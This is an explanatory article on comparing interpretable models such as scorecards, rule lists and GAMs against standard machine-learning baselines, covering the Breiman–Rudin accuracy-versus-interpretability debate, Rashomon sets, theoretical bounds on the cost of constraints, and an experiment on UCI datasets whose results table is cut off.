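# Using standard machine-learning models as a baseline for judging interpretable ones

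## The procedure and the dispute behind it

An interpretable model is a predictive model simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each prediction. A black-box model, such as a vote among several hundred decision trees, is too complex to follow in this way, but it may predict better. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on the data. An analyst can find out fairly easily by fitting several ordinary models, called baseline models, without regard to readability, and comparing any simpler model's predictive performance with that of the best baseline. The practice is used mainly with tabular data (rows and columns with meaningful headings) and for decisions about credit, bail or medical treatment, where the people affected have reason to ask how a prediction was made.

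*Model Class Selection* (Cecil and Mentch, 2025) introduces the problem of choosing among kinds of model with the example of a lender that wants to predict whether an applicant will default within a year. The lender has a table of past loans, with one row per borrower. Most columns hold features, which are facts available at the time of application, such as income and existing debt. One column holds the label, which records whether the borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm takes these rows and returns a model, which turns a new applicant's features into a prediction.

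A model can do well on the rows it learned from by memorising chance details, which is called overfitting. A tree with a separate leaf for every past borrower would make no errors on past loans but could be useless on next year's. So the analyst fits the model on one part of the table, the training data, and counts errors only on another part, the test data. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalls a project to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles, where he fitted on five years of records and tested on the next two. When rows are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The analyst divides the table into, say, ten parts, holds out each part in turn while fitting on the other nine, and averages the ten error figures.

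Most algorithms also have settings to tune, and it is easy to misuse the test data by accident when tuning them. Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the firm Fair, Isaac, admitted in a comment printed with Breiman's paper that analysts sometimes peek at the test sample while tuning, which biases the result. Analysts can avoid this by tuning with cross-validation within the training data and using the test data only once.

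### The steps in order

To illustrate the procedure with invented figures, suppose 15 per cent of a lender's past loans ended in default. Predicting that nobody defaults then gives an error rate of 15 per cent, so a model must have a lower error rate to be useful.

1. Fit several standard learners of different kinds, tune each with ordinary care, and estimate its error on held-out rows.
2. Record the lowest error and the spread. Say that five learners err on between 11.0 and 11.6 per cent of loans.
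3. Fix a tolerance, the largest loss of performance at which two models still count as about equally good. The lender, knowing what a missed default costs, might choose half a percentage point.
4. Run a constrained search, an optimisation that looks for an accurate model only among those that meet an interpretability constraint, for example scorecards with at most eight items.
5. Compare the best interpretable model with the best baseline on the same held-out rows. The difference is the accuracy gap.
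6. If the gap lies within the tolerance, accept the simple model. If it does not, search further, loosen the constraint, or keep the complex model and live with its opacity.

The analyst sets the tolerance before the search because, after seeing the gap, they could always choose a tolerance that excuses it. Cecil and Mentch use the same quantity in a formal test of whether a simple class of models can match a complex one. In their test, it is the amount by which the error must improve before a trade-off counts. They set it close to zero in their experiments, so any reliable improvement counted against the simple class. They compared linear models with random forests on a varied collection of real datasets. The test rejected the linear class on some datasets and not on others, with no obvious connection to the number of rows or columns, so the lender cannot tell from the size of its dataset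 whether a simple model will match a complex one.

Step four is the expensive one. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes the search as the minimisation of a sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size might mean the number of leaves in a tree or of items on a scorecard. The number λ sets how much training accuracy the search can trade for a smaller model. At λ = 0.01, making the model one term smaller is worth a loss of one percentage point. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, generalise this to any measure of loss, any penalty for poor readability and any hard constraint that suits the domain, such as a rule that predicted risk may never fall as debt rises. The best model is hard to compute because there are far too many possible trees or rule lists to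 try one by one. The points on a scorecard must also be whole numbers, so the search can't simply follow a gradient to the best answer.

If the gap is wider than the tolerance, either the search missed a good simple model or the constraint rules out every good model. Rudin notes that analysts cannot tell which has happened when they use older algorithms, which add one condition at a time and never reconsider the whole model. If an algorithm proves that its model is the best the constraint allows on the training data, the search has not missed a better one, and only a looser constraint or better features can help. The baseline shows that at least its own level of accuracy is attainable, but higher accuracy may also be possible, and a carelessly tuned baseline will make almost any scorecard look good.

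### The models on each side

Five kinds of model usually serve as baselines. One is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. Another is the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, or branching sequences of yes-or-no questions. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the rows, and each question is chosen using a small random subset of the features. A third kind, gradient-boosted trees, adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

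A support vector machine represents each borrower as a point in space and fits the boundary with the widest margin between defaulters and the rest. It can produce a curved boundary by using products of features as additional features. Breiman estimates that 30 features and all their products up to the fourth degree make about 40,000 features in total. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts all the weights together.

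Among interpretable models, a sparse decision tree is a single tree with few leaves, so a reader can trace one applicant's path from top to bottom. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. Rudin prints a complete one that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

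An integer scorecard assigns whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. One that Rudin reproduces has five items, all about prior arrests and age at release, and its totals run from −1 (a risk of 11.9 per cent) to 4 (95.3 per cent). A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per feature, and a reader can plot and inspect each curve. The curves matter because a plain linear score must rise or fall with age at a constant rate, whereas the risk of reoffending ought to fall with age and then level off, as Rudin (2025) observes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

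The model class to search depends on the data and the user. Rudin and colleagues recommend trees and rule lists for categorical features that interact in complicated ways, scorecards when the user has to memorize the model, and GAMs for continuous features that interact at most in pairs. Our lender, whose data includes incomes and debts, would probably begin with a GAM or a scorecard.

Logistic regression and single trees can serve as either interpretable models or baselines, because their readability depends on their size. A loan officer can check a logistic regression on six features by hand, but one with several hundred features and their products is in practice a black box, even though the arithmetic is the same. Likewise, a tree grown without a size limit may have 200 conditions where five would have done as well. Both kinds of model are quick to fit, so an analyst can easily include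 them among the baselines. If a small one already performs within the tolerance of the boosted trees, the computationally intensive search for an interpretable model may be unnecessary.

### Accuracy against simplicity

The comparison is worth running because respected people have claimed to know in advance how it will come out, and they disagree.

Breiman held that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and he called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that prefers simpler explanations. He wrote, "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." As evidence, he compared random forests on ten datasets with single trees grown by CART, an algorithm that he and three colleagues had published in 1984. The forest had the lower test error every time. It misclassified 2.9 per cent of cases in breast cancer data, compared with 5.9 per cent for the tree, and 3.4 per cent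 of printed letters, compared with 12.4 per cent. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

Breiman also argued that people want a readable model because they want to learn how the outcome depends on the features, and that they learn something false from one that predicts badly. His example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression on all 19 features reduced this to 17.4 per cent, and a random forest to 12.3. Judging by the regression weights, features 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting survival for everyone. In the forest, features 12 and 17 mattered most. Breiman therefore advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to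 understand the model afterwards.

A logistic regression on feature 12 alone, which he mentions only briefly, erred on 15.7 per cent of patients, less than the regression on all nineteen features. The black box had led him to a single-feature model that closed a third of the gap. The improvement amounts to only two or three of the 155 patients, so it is weak evidence, but it is an early example of using an opaque model to find a transparent one.

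Fifteen years later, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, opened a programme on explainable AI. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It based this claim on the history of AI. Early systems drew logical inferences over symbols that people could read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed on real problems. The methods that succeeded construct their own internal representations, which people cannot read.

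The day after the call appeared, the programme's manager presented a chart to prospective applicants. The chart, in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), plots accuracy against explainability for techniques ranging from neural networks to decision trees. It has no scale and no data behind it, and its explainability axis is marked "notional". In a later account of the programme, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha again describe the graph as notional, and write more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension between the two. The programme did aim to reduce this tension, and it planned to run existing methods on the test problems to obtain baseline measurements.

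Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, used the chart as her main example in an article that she circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019. She called it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On structured data with meaningful features, she found, complex classifiers often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She asked what experiment could have produced DARPA's curve, and whether it would be fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also argued that interpretability may raise accuracy, because analysts seldom fit a model just once to a fixed table. They look at the result, correct mistakes in the data and fit again, and a model they can read makes the mistakes easier to find. She still saw a use for black boxes in this work, "to obtain baseline levels of performance",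 though not usually as the end product.

Two proposals for regulation followed. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under either rule, the comparison in step five would be a legal duty rather than just good practice.

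The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Rudin and colleagues grant that sparsity nearly always lowers accuracy somewhat, especially in extremely small models. But they deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they define domain by domain and judge over the whole process of cleaning data and refitting models. This makes their thesis more plausible but also harder to refute, because a definition that can vary with the problem can usually accommodate a model that does well. They add that interpretable models also perform competitively on fixed datasets, a claim that can be tested.

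Rudin's later reply to Breiman notes that by "simple" he meant linear models and CART trees. CART builds a tree one split at a time without optimising the whole, so his table, in which CART loses to a forest, does not rule out a better tree. Rudin also separates problems with label noise, where the outcome is partly random even when all the features are known, from problems without it, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. She expects simple models to match complex ones only on the noisy problems. Breiman's results partly fit this. On diabetes data, where both methods misclassify about a quarter of the cases, the forest's error rate was only 1.1 points lower than the tree's, while the large gains came on letters and handwritten digits, whose labels are hardly in doubt. But on a set of glass samples the forest's error rate was 22.0 per cent and the tree's was 30.4, so a high error rate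 does not guarantee that a simple model will do as well as a complex one.

Hoadley had already told Breiman that scorecards could be both accurate and readable, and had jokingly proposed a "Ping-Pong theorem". It said that if Fair, Isaac showed Breiman the performance of its best model, he would beat it with a random forest, and if he then showed them the forest's performance, they would beat that with a scorecard. This is effectively the baseline procedure, with a rival's score as the target for a constrained model. Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's case was an exception, whereas Rudin says it is the norm. Estimating how often readable models can be as accurate as standard ones takes many datasets, but the lender has only one and can measure the gap on it directly.

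### Rashomon sets and the advice to run standard methods first

The explicit advice to begin with standard methods comes from *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), revised in 2022 as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. The paper starts with the roughly 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30 for a linear regression. Breiman observed that many of the resulting models will generally come within one per cent of the lowest error while differing widely in which features matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

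Semenova and colleagues make the effect measurable. For a given class of models, dataset and tolerance, the Rashomon set consists of every model in the class whose training loss exceeds the lowest in the class by no more than the tolerance. They argue that if the set is large, it is reasonable to expect some of its members to have other virtues, such as sparsity, fairness or agreement with what experts know.

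They advise that "it is beneficial to run the standard machine learning methods first", because running half a dozen standard algorithms is easier than searching for a model under constraints. If the algorithms all perform about equally well without overfitting, the reason may be a large Rashomon set, in which case the constrained search has a fair chance of success. They present this inference only as a possibility. The Rashomon set is defined by the training loss of every model in a class, but the analyst sees only held-out scores for a handful of fitted models. Inferring from those scores that a simple accurate model exists requires assumptions about how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones.

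## What theory says about the cost of a constraint

A constraint affects accuracy partly because it leaves fewer models to choose from. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, start from this fact because people do not agree on what interpretability is. They assume only that someone can label each model in a large class, F₂, as interpretable or not. The interpretable models form a smaller class, F₁. The labels may depend on the task and the audience but not on the training data, so the analysis does not cover an analyst who fits a model first and then decides that it is readable enough.

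F₂ has to contain both the baselines and the interpretable models. The class of random forests does not include scorecards, so the natural choice for F₂ is the union of all the model classes the analyst tries. Semenova, Rudin and Parr make the same choice in the experiments of *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*.

### Three parts of an accuracy gap

Write L(f) for the error rate that a model f would have over all the cases it could ever meet, and L̂(f) for its error rate on the training data. The approximation error of a class is the lowest L(f) of any model in it, and it does not depend on the sample. Every member of F₁ is also a member of F₂, so

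min L(f) over F₂ ≤ min L(f) over F₁

A constraint can therefore raise the approximation error or leave it alone, but it can never lower it.

With a finite sample, though, a learner seldom picks the best model in its class. Estimation error is the difference in L between the model it picks and the best one. Let f̂ be the model with the fewest training errors and f* the model with the lowest true error. Then

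L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L̂(f̂)] + [L̂(f̂) − L(f*)]

Since f̂ has the fewest training errors, L̂(f̂) is no larger than L̂(f*), and the second bracket is at most L̂(f*) − L(f*). Each bracket is therefore at most the difference between one model's training error and its true error, so the estimation error is at most twice the largest such difference in the class. Removing models cannot increase that largest difference, so the constraint either lowers the upper bound on estimation error or leaves it unchanged. Reducing this bound does not guarantee a smaller error, but a small class does contain fewer models that fit the training rows by luck.

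The ceiling is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of rows and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Ten times as much data therefore lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 3.2. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the best model in F₂ errs on 10.0 per cent of loans and the best scorecard on 10.8, and that estimation error shrinks at this rate.

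| Past loans | Unconstrained class: approximation + estimation error | Scorecards: approximation + estimation error | Effect of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10.0 + 0.3 = 10.3 | 10.8 + 0.1 = 10.9 | loss of 0.6 points |
| 20,000 | 10.0 + 1.0 = 11.0 | 10.8 + 0.2 = 11.0 | no change |
| 2,000 | 10.0 + 3.2 = 13.2 | 10.8 + 0.6 = 11.4 | gain of 1.8 points |

The constraint is the same in every row and only the amount of data differs, so a lender that accepts a scorecard based on 20,000 loans should repeat the comparison when it has 200,000. The gain in the bottom row is probably overstated, because an analyst who tunes a forest on 2,000 records will get a simpler forest with a smaller estimation error.

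The derivation also assumed that the learner finds the model with the fewest training errors, and most algorithms do not. The training error they leave on the table is optimisation error, and it adds to the observed gap as far as it carries over to new cases:

accuracy gap = rise in approximation error + change in estimation error + change in optimisation error

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the third term can account for the whole difference between two models. A rule might predict default if any of three clauses holds, where each clause is a list of conditions joined by "and". The same rule can be written as a longer list of three-way "or" statements that must all hold, one for each way of picking a condition from every clause. Three clauses of four conditions each produce 64 statements. The two forms classify every case the same way, but the best known algorithms can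 efficiently find only the long one. When some rule of this kind fits the data perfectly, both forms have zero approximation error, but an analyst who insists on the short form may still end up with a worse model.

### A ceiling for shape constraints

For one family of constraints, recent theory limits how far the approximation error can rise, and an analyst can estimate the limit from two ordinary baselines. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, considers shape constraints, such as the rule that predicted risk may never fall as debt rises. A model that ignores debt satisfies this rule, since its prediction stays the same whatever the debt. The worst the rule can do is to make the search discard the debt column, and so

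0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ cost of dropping the constrained features

Suppose the lender's boosted trees have an error rate of 11.0 per cent with the debt column and 11.3 per cent without it. The rule should then add no more than about 0.3 points to the error rate. That is within the lender's tolerance, and the lender can work it out before fitting a constrained model. The same upper bound applies to convexity constraints, limits on how steeply a prediction may change, and penalties of any strength that are zero when the model ignores the feature. Kriuk also shows that this bound cannot be lowered in general. If a single yes-or-no feature predicts the label perfectly but in the opposite direction to the constraint, the constraint raises the error from zero to one half, as removing the feature would.

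Kriuk tried this on 26,681 wildfire records, with constraints on four weather variables. Dropping the four variables lowered the score (macro-F1, a measure combining misses and false alarms, averaged over the severity classes) by 0.043, and constraining them lowered it by 0.018. Both drops are small partly because latitude and longitude, which Kriuk left unconstrained, are enough on their own to reach 93 per cent of the full model's score. Without the coordinates, the same constraint lowered the score about seven times as much. A small drop may therefore mean only that other features can stand in for the constrained ones.

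The inequality holds exactly for the best models in each class, but fitted models can violate it. In Kriuk's experiments they did so by as much as 0.022, so the smaller of the two performance losses just mentioned is too small for the measurement to resolve. The ceiling also does not apply to a limit of eight items on a scorecard or to a GAM's ban on interactions, because a model that ignores debt can still use more than eight items or include interactions.

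### What a large Rashomon set guarantees

For sparsity and most other limits on form, the lender still needs a reason to think that the approximation error will rise only a little. Semenova, Rudin and Parr look for one by asking when the complex class must contain a simple model nearly as good as its best one.

In symbols, the Rashomon set of a class F with tolerance θ is

R̂set(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

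where L̂ may now be any average training loss and f̂ is the model that minimises it. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

R̂ratio(F, θ) = |R̂set(F, θ)| / |F|

If 30 out of 1,000 candidate scorecards come within the tolerance of the best one, the Rashomon ratio is 3 per cent. For an infinite class, an analyst can measure volume instead of counting models, or weight the models by a prior distribution. The true Rashomon set, Rset(F, γ), which no analyst can observe, is defined the same way, but with the true loss L and a tolerance γ.

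Membership in the Rashomon set depends on the best model in the class, which may itself be poor. If the features are worthless, all models are about equally bad and the Rashomon ratio is large. Semenova and colleagues prove that in ordinary linear regression the volume of the Rashomon set depends only on the features, not on the outcomes. A large ratio therefore doesn't show that any model predicts well, so the analyst also has to check the baseline's accuracy.

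Their Theorem 5 concerns two finite classes, F₁ inside F₂, and a loss that never exceeds b. It assumes that at least one simple model belongs to the true Rashomon set of F₂, though nobody need know which. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of the data,

L(f₂*) − b√[(log|F₁| + log(2/ε)) / 2n] ≤ L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f₂*) + γ + b√[log(1/ε) / 2n]

Here f₂* is the complex model with the lowest true loss, and f̂₁ is the simple model with the lowest training loss. A search among the simple models will find one whose training loss is close to the true loss of f₂*. The right-hand side holds because the unknown good simple model has a true loss within γ of that of f₂*, and its training loss is unlikely to be much higher than its true loss. The training loss of f̂₁ is at least as low as that model's.

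For example, with 20,000 loans, 100,000 possible scorecards and the approximation errors from the table, γ is 0.8 points, and the training error of the best scorecard lies between 7.9 and 11.9 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. That range is about eight times as wide as the lender's tolerance, so the theorem gives the lender a reason to search for a good scorecard but only a rough estimate of its error.

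Theorem 6 replaces the assumption that a good simple model exists with an assumption about how the simple models are spread. Imagine that somebody forms F₁ by drawing N functions at random from F₂, before seeing any data. If a share r of F₂ is good, a single draw misses the good functions with probability 1 − r, and all N draws miss them with probability at most (1 − r)^N. To keep this below ε, the true Rashomon ratio must satisfy

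Rratio(F₂, γ) ≥ 1 − ε^(1/N)

The bound in Theorem 5 then holds with probability at least (1 − ε)², one factor for the draw of functions and one for the draw of data. For 99 per cent confidence, set (1 − ε)² = 0.99, which makes ε about 0.005. With N = 100,000,

1 − 0.005^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.000053, or 0.0053 per cent

The required ratio is 0.053 per cent with 10,000 simple functions and 0.53 per cent with 1,000. In both cases, the functions drawn must include about five good ones on average.

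Complex classes are enormous, and the largest ratios that Semenova and colleagues estimated on real data fall short of 0.0053 per cent by more than thirty orders of magnitude. They also acknowledge that the random draw is artificial. Scorecards all share one additive form, so they may all lie in the same small part of F₂.

Theorem 7 drops the random draw and uses training loss. It also uses a distance between models that is small when their predictions are similar. It assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ for some constant K, and that every model in the Rashomon set of F₂ has a simple model within a distance δ. The set then contains at least as many simple models as its packing number, which is the largest number of models in it that are all more than 2δ apart.

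In F₂, similar models lie close together. The Rashomon set is a region of this space, possibly in several separate pieces, and every model in it lies within δ of a simple model. If we place non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each centred on a model in the set, every ball contains at least one simple model, and no two balls share one. If four balls fit, then, at least four simple models lie in or near the set. When a ball extends beyond the set, its simple model may lie outside, but smoothness ensures that the loss there exceeds the tolerance by at most Kδ.

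These simple models also generalise well, because the possible difference between their training and true loss depends on the complexity of F₁ alone.

The analyst knows b and K from the choice of loss, although a plain count of errors is not smooth in the required sense. A tiny change in a score near the cut-off can flip a prediction. The other assumptions are harder to check. Theorem 5 depends on true losses, which nobody observes. Theorem 7 requires a simple neighbour for every model in a set that is usually too large to list. Approximation theory shows that such neighbours exist for some pairs of classes. Decision trees, for instance, can approximate smooth functions to any accuracy, but may need a great many leaves. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider the closeness assumption reasonable and point out that any ensemble of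 boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may be no easier to read than the ensemble.

### From noisy labels to simpler models

If large Rashomon sets are common in real data, something must produce them. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose label noise. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that no application form records, such as losing a job the following spring. In the simplest version of their model, chance flips each label with probability ρ, which is less than one half. A model with error rate L on clean labels then has the error rate

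(1 − ρ)L + ρ(1 − L) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

on noisy ones. From here the argument takes four steps.

Noise makes the loss more variable. A model's loss on a random case is one if it errs and zero otherwise, so the variance of the loss is L(1 − L), where L is the model's error rate. When the noise rate ρ is 0.1, a model that errs on 10 per cent of clean cases errs on 18 per cent of noisy ones, and the variance rises from 0.090 to 0.148.

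Greater variance makes training error a poorer guide to true error. With probability at least 1 − ε, every model in the true Rashomon set satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(M/ε) + √[(2σ²/n) log(M/ε)]

where M is the number of models in that set and σ² is the largest variance among them. In the example, the square-root term grows by about 28 per cent. This is only an upper limit, so it could rise without any more overfitting taking place. But when the researchers flipped labels in four real datasets and grew trees of a fixed depth, the gap between training and validation accuracy did widen.

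An analyst who sees this gap in cross-validation chooses a simpler model class. The researchers imitated this by using cross-validation to set the depth of CART trees. As they added noise, the chosen depth fell, and so did the chosen number of trees in a boosted ensemble.

Finally, the simpler class has the larger Rashomon ratio. The researchers prove this for trees in which every branch has the same depth. As the permitted depth grows, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones, so the share of good trees shrinks. The proof assumes that some features are useless on their own, and that in every good tree each leaf gets more cases right than wrong, by at least θ times the number of rows. The researchers consider both assumptions typical of practice, but the one about leaves is fairly strict. At a tolerance of one percentage point, it rules out trees of seven levels,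 because their 128 leaves cannot each have a margin of one per cent of the data. If the ratio is large, the analyst can apply the packing argument again and hope for a still simpler model.

The analyst's move to a simpler class bears most directly on the accuracy gap. The analyst makes that move because the simpler class predicts better on held-out rows, which is the fall in estimation error that Dziugaite and colleagues describe. A large ratio in the new class shows only that many of its models are about as good as its best. "Simpler" is also relative. Cross-validation might reduce a boosted ensemble from 300 trees to 100, which is still too many for anyone to read.

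Noise also affects the Rashomon set without any action by an analyst. By the formula for the noisy error rate, flipping labels multiplies the difference between any two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ. Models with clean error rates of 10.0 and 10.6 per cent have noisy error rates of 18.0 and 18.5, so a tolerance of half a point excludes the worse model before the flips and includes it afterwards. No model can leave the set in this way, so random label flips cannot shrink the true Rashomon set in expectation (Theorem 8 of Semenova, Rudin and Parr). They may leave it unchanged if no model was just outside the tolerance.

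Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (2024), turn the same contraction into a statement about size. A search with a penalty of λ on size gives the same result on noisy labels, in expectation, as it would on clean labels with the larger penalty

λ / (1 − 2ρ)

If random noise flips a quarter of the labels, the penalty doubles, so at λ = 0.01 an extra leaf must reduce clean error by two percentage points instead of one to be worth adding. Boner and colleagues also show that models that enter the Rashomon set because of the noise are simpler than the best model for clean data, if the noise has moved that best model far enough from the new optimum.

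However, they also prove that the smaller model fits the clean labels less well. Whether this matters depends on the source of the noise. If a clerk entered some defaults wrongly, the scorecard may do as well as the forest on the recorded labels but predict real defaults worse. If the noise comes from chance events in borrowers' lives, there are no cleaner labels to predict, and the lender will experience only the small difference between the models on noisy outcomes.

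Noise in the features can have a similar effect. Semenova and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that in ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), random errors in the features act as a stronger penalty and enlarge the Rashomon ratio.

### Nearly deterministic labels

When the features almost completely determine the label, most of this pressure towards simplicity disappears. The losses vary little, cross-validation gives the analyst less reason to choose a smaller model class, and the differences between models barely shrink.

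The good models also have less room to differ. Semenova and colleagues measure their variety by pattern diversity, the average share of training cases on which two distinct sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree. They prove that it is at most

2(L̂(f̂) + θ)(1 − L̂(f̂) − θ) + 2θ

With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the formula allows the good models to disagree on up to 21 per cent of cases when the best model's training error is 11 per cent, but on only up to 6 per cent when that error is 2 per cent. It sets no minimum level of disagreement, so noise makes variety possible but does not guarantee it. In their experiments on 12 datasets, diversity usually rose as they flipped more labels, though it stayed about the same on two of the noisier datasets.

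Dziugaite and colleagues describe a condition that can reverse the usual advantage of a small class. When the best model in a class has an error close to zero, estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/n instead of √(C/n), where C measures the capacity of the class and n is the number of rows. For example, with 10,000 rows, a complex class of capacity 100 might contain a nearly perfect model while a simple class of capacity 10 does not. Ignoring constants, the limit on estimation error is then 0.010 for the complex class and 0.032 for the simple one, so the constraint could raise both approximation error and estimation error.

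Clean labels do not always lead to a trade-off. Rudin and colleagues cite MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well because the classes lie far apart. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found the same pattern in a small mathematical example with one feature, where the model is a single cut-off between two bell curves of equal spread, one for each class. The range of good cut-offs is narrowest when the curves' centres are about two standard deviations apart, and it widens if they move closer together or further apart. The authors checked this numerically but did not prove it. At two standard deviations the best cut-off misclassifies about 16 per cent of cases, so moderate noise is the least favourable in this example.

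The hard case is a label that a complicated function determines without noise. Rudin and colleagues note that tiny Rashomon sets are easy to construct this way, and that an analyst does so when approximating a fitted black box, because the labels are then the black box's predictions, which contain no randomness. For this case, *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives bounds relating an explanation's complexity to its error for several kinds of function. A scorecard that approximates a forest badly may still predict defaults as well as the forest does, so the lender should test both against real outcomes.

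### When many good models include no simple one

Rudin restates the theory as the claim that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity do not generally occur together. She requires that the outcomes be noisy enough and that the simple class be able to represent the complex one sufficiently well, and her claim depends heavily on the second condition.

Suppose that loans default when exactly one of two conditions holds, and that all four combinations are equally common. The table also has twenty irrelevant columns. A vast number of complex models predict these defaults almost perfectly and differ only in how they treat rare combinations of the irrelevant columns. Forests, boosted trees and neural networks could all find such models and agree closely. But none of these accurate models is additive, because an additive score can get at most three of the four combinations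 right. Every scorecard and every GAM without interactions therefore errs on at least a quarter of the loans.

A tree with four leaves solves this problem perfectly, so the failure comes from using that form of model for this outcome. In a harder version, where default depends on whether an odd number of ten conditions hold, an exact tree would need 1,024 leaves, although the rule can be stated in one short sentence.

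Theorem 7 excludes such cases by assuming that every good complex model has a simple neighbour. Under this assumption, the size of the Rashomon set matters less than one might expect. If the neighbours are close enough that Kδ is below the tolerance, the simple neighbour of the best complex model is already good enough, even if the set contains hardly anything else. A large set helps when the simple models are further apart, because it will contain one even if none is close to the best complex model.

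Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes of multiplicity and so gives further reasons not to infer that a simple model exists just because many good ones do. Some multiplicity is statistical, because small samples and noise make models hard to tell apart. This fades as data accumulate, which fits the lender's loss in the table at 200,000 loans. At a fixed tolerance it need not fade completely, because label flips also compress the differences in true error. Some multiplicity is structural and persists with any amount of data. In a neural network, for example, reordering the units of a layer changes the weights but not the predictions, so a layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent versions. Counting these as different models would enlarge the Rashomon set without making it any more likely to contain a scorecard.

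Multiplicity can also come from the analyst's choices. Parikh observes that a restriction that excludes the true model often leaves many approximations that are about equally good. If a lender finds hundreds of scorecards with nearly the same error, the scorecards may all miss the same interaction. Only a comparison with a baseline from outside the class of scorecards would reveal this.

Rudin writes that neural networks have made no dent in many noisy problems "because they can't", which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. The theorems give conditions under which a good simple model exists. They do not rule out a better complex model where the simple class approximates poorly, or where there is enough data to reveal a small real difference. They also do not imply that the Rashomon set is large when the lender's five learners agree, so the case for that inference rests on experiments.

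## Testing whether agreement among methods signals a simple model

The main evidence comes from an experiment in the 2022 version of the paper by Semenova and colleagues. They used 38 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection long used to compare learning algorithms. The datasets range from 100 to 245,057 rows, and each has two classes. Where the original had more, the researchers merged some classes or kept only two. For example, one collection of handwritten digits supplied both a dataset of zeros and ones and a dataset of fours and nines.

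On each dataset, the researchers ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and support vector machines with curved boundaries, tuning settings such as tree depth to limit overfitting. They counted logistic regression and CART as simple and the other three as complex. They then estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio and checked whether the five methods performed similarly on datasets where the ratio was large.

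### How the researchers estimated the ratio

Nobody can count the good models in a union of five classes, so the researchers used decision trees of depth seven, which have 128 leaves, as a stand-in. Deep enough trees can approximate many other kinds of model, though the researchers warn that they may be a poor substitute on other data, such as images.

A tree with random questions and random labels on its leaves is almost never any good, so plain random sampling would find nothing. The researchers therefore drew the questions at random but labelled each leaf according to the training rows that reached it. They drew 250,000 trees per cross-validation fold and counted those whose training error was within five percentage points of the lowest error that any of the five methods had achieved. To correct for the help they had given with the labels, they multiplied by the chance of guessing all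 128 labels with coin tosses:

estimated ratio = share of sampled trees within the tolerance × (1/2)^128

The second factor is about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, or 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ per cent. This is the highest possible score, which a dataset reaches when every sampled tree qualifies. The lowest score above zero is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² per cent, when only one tree in 250,000 qualifies. Semenova and colleagues call ratios around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent large and those of 10⁻⁴⁰ per cent or less small.

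Dividing an estimate by the maximum recovers the share of sampled trees that qualified, which is easier to interpret. The table shows this share for the eight datasets the researchers chose as examples.

| Dataset | Estimated ratio (per cent) | Sampled trees within five points | Accuracy of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card (defaults) | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | all | similar |
| Voting (party of US politicians) | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁷ | 75% | similar |
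| HTRU_2 (pulsars) | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁷ | 59% | similar |
| Mammographic Masses | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷ | 47% | similar |
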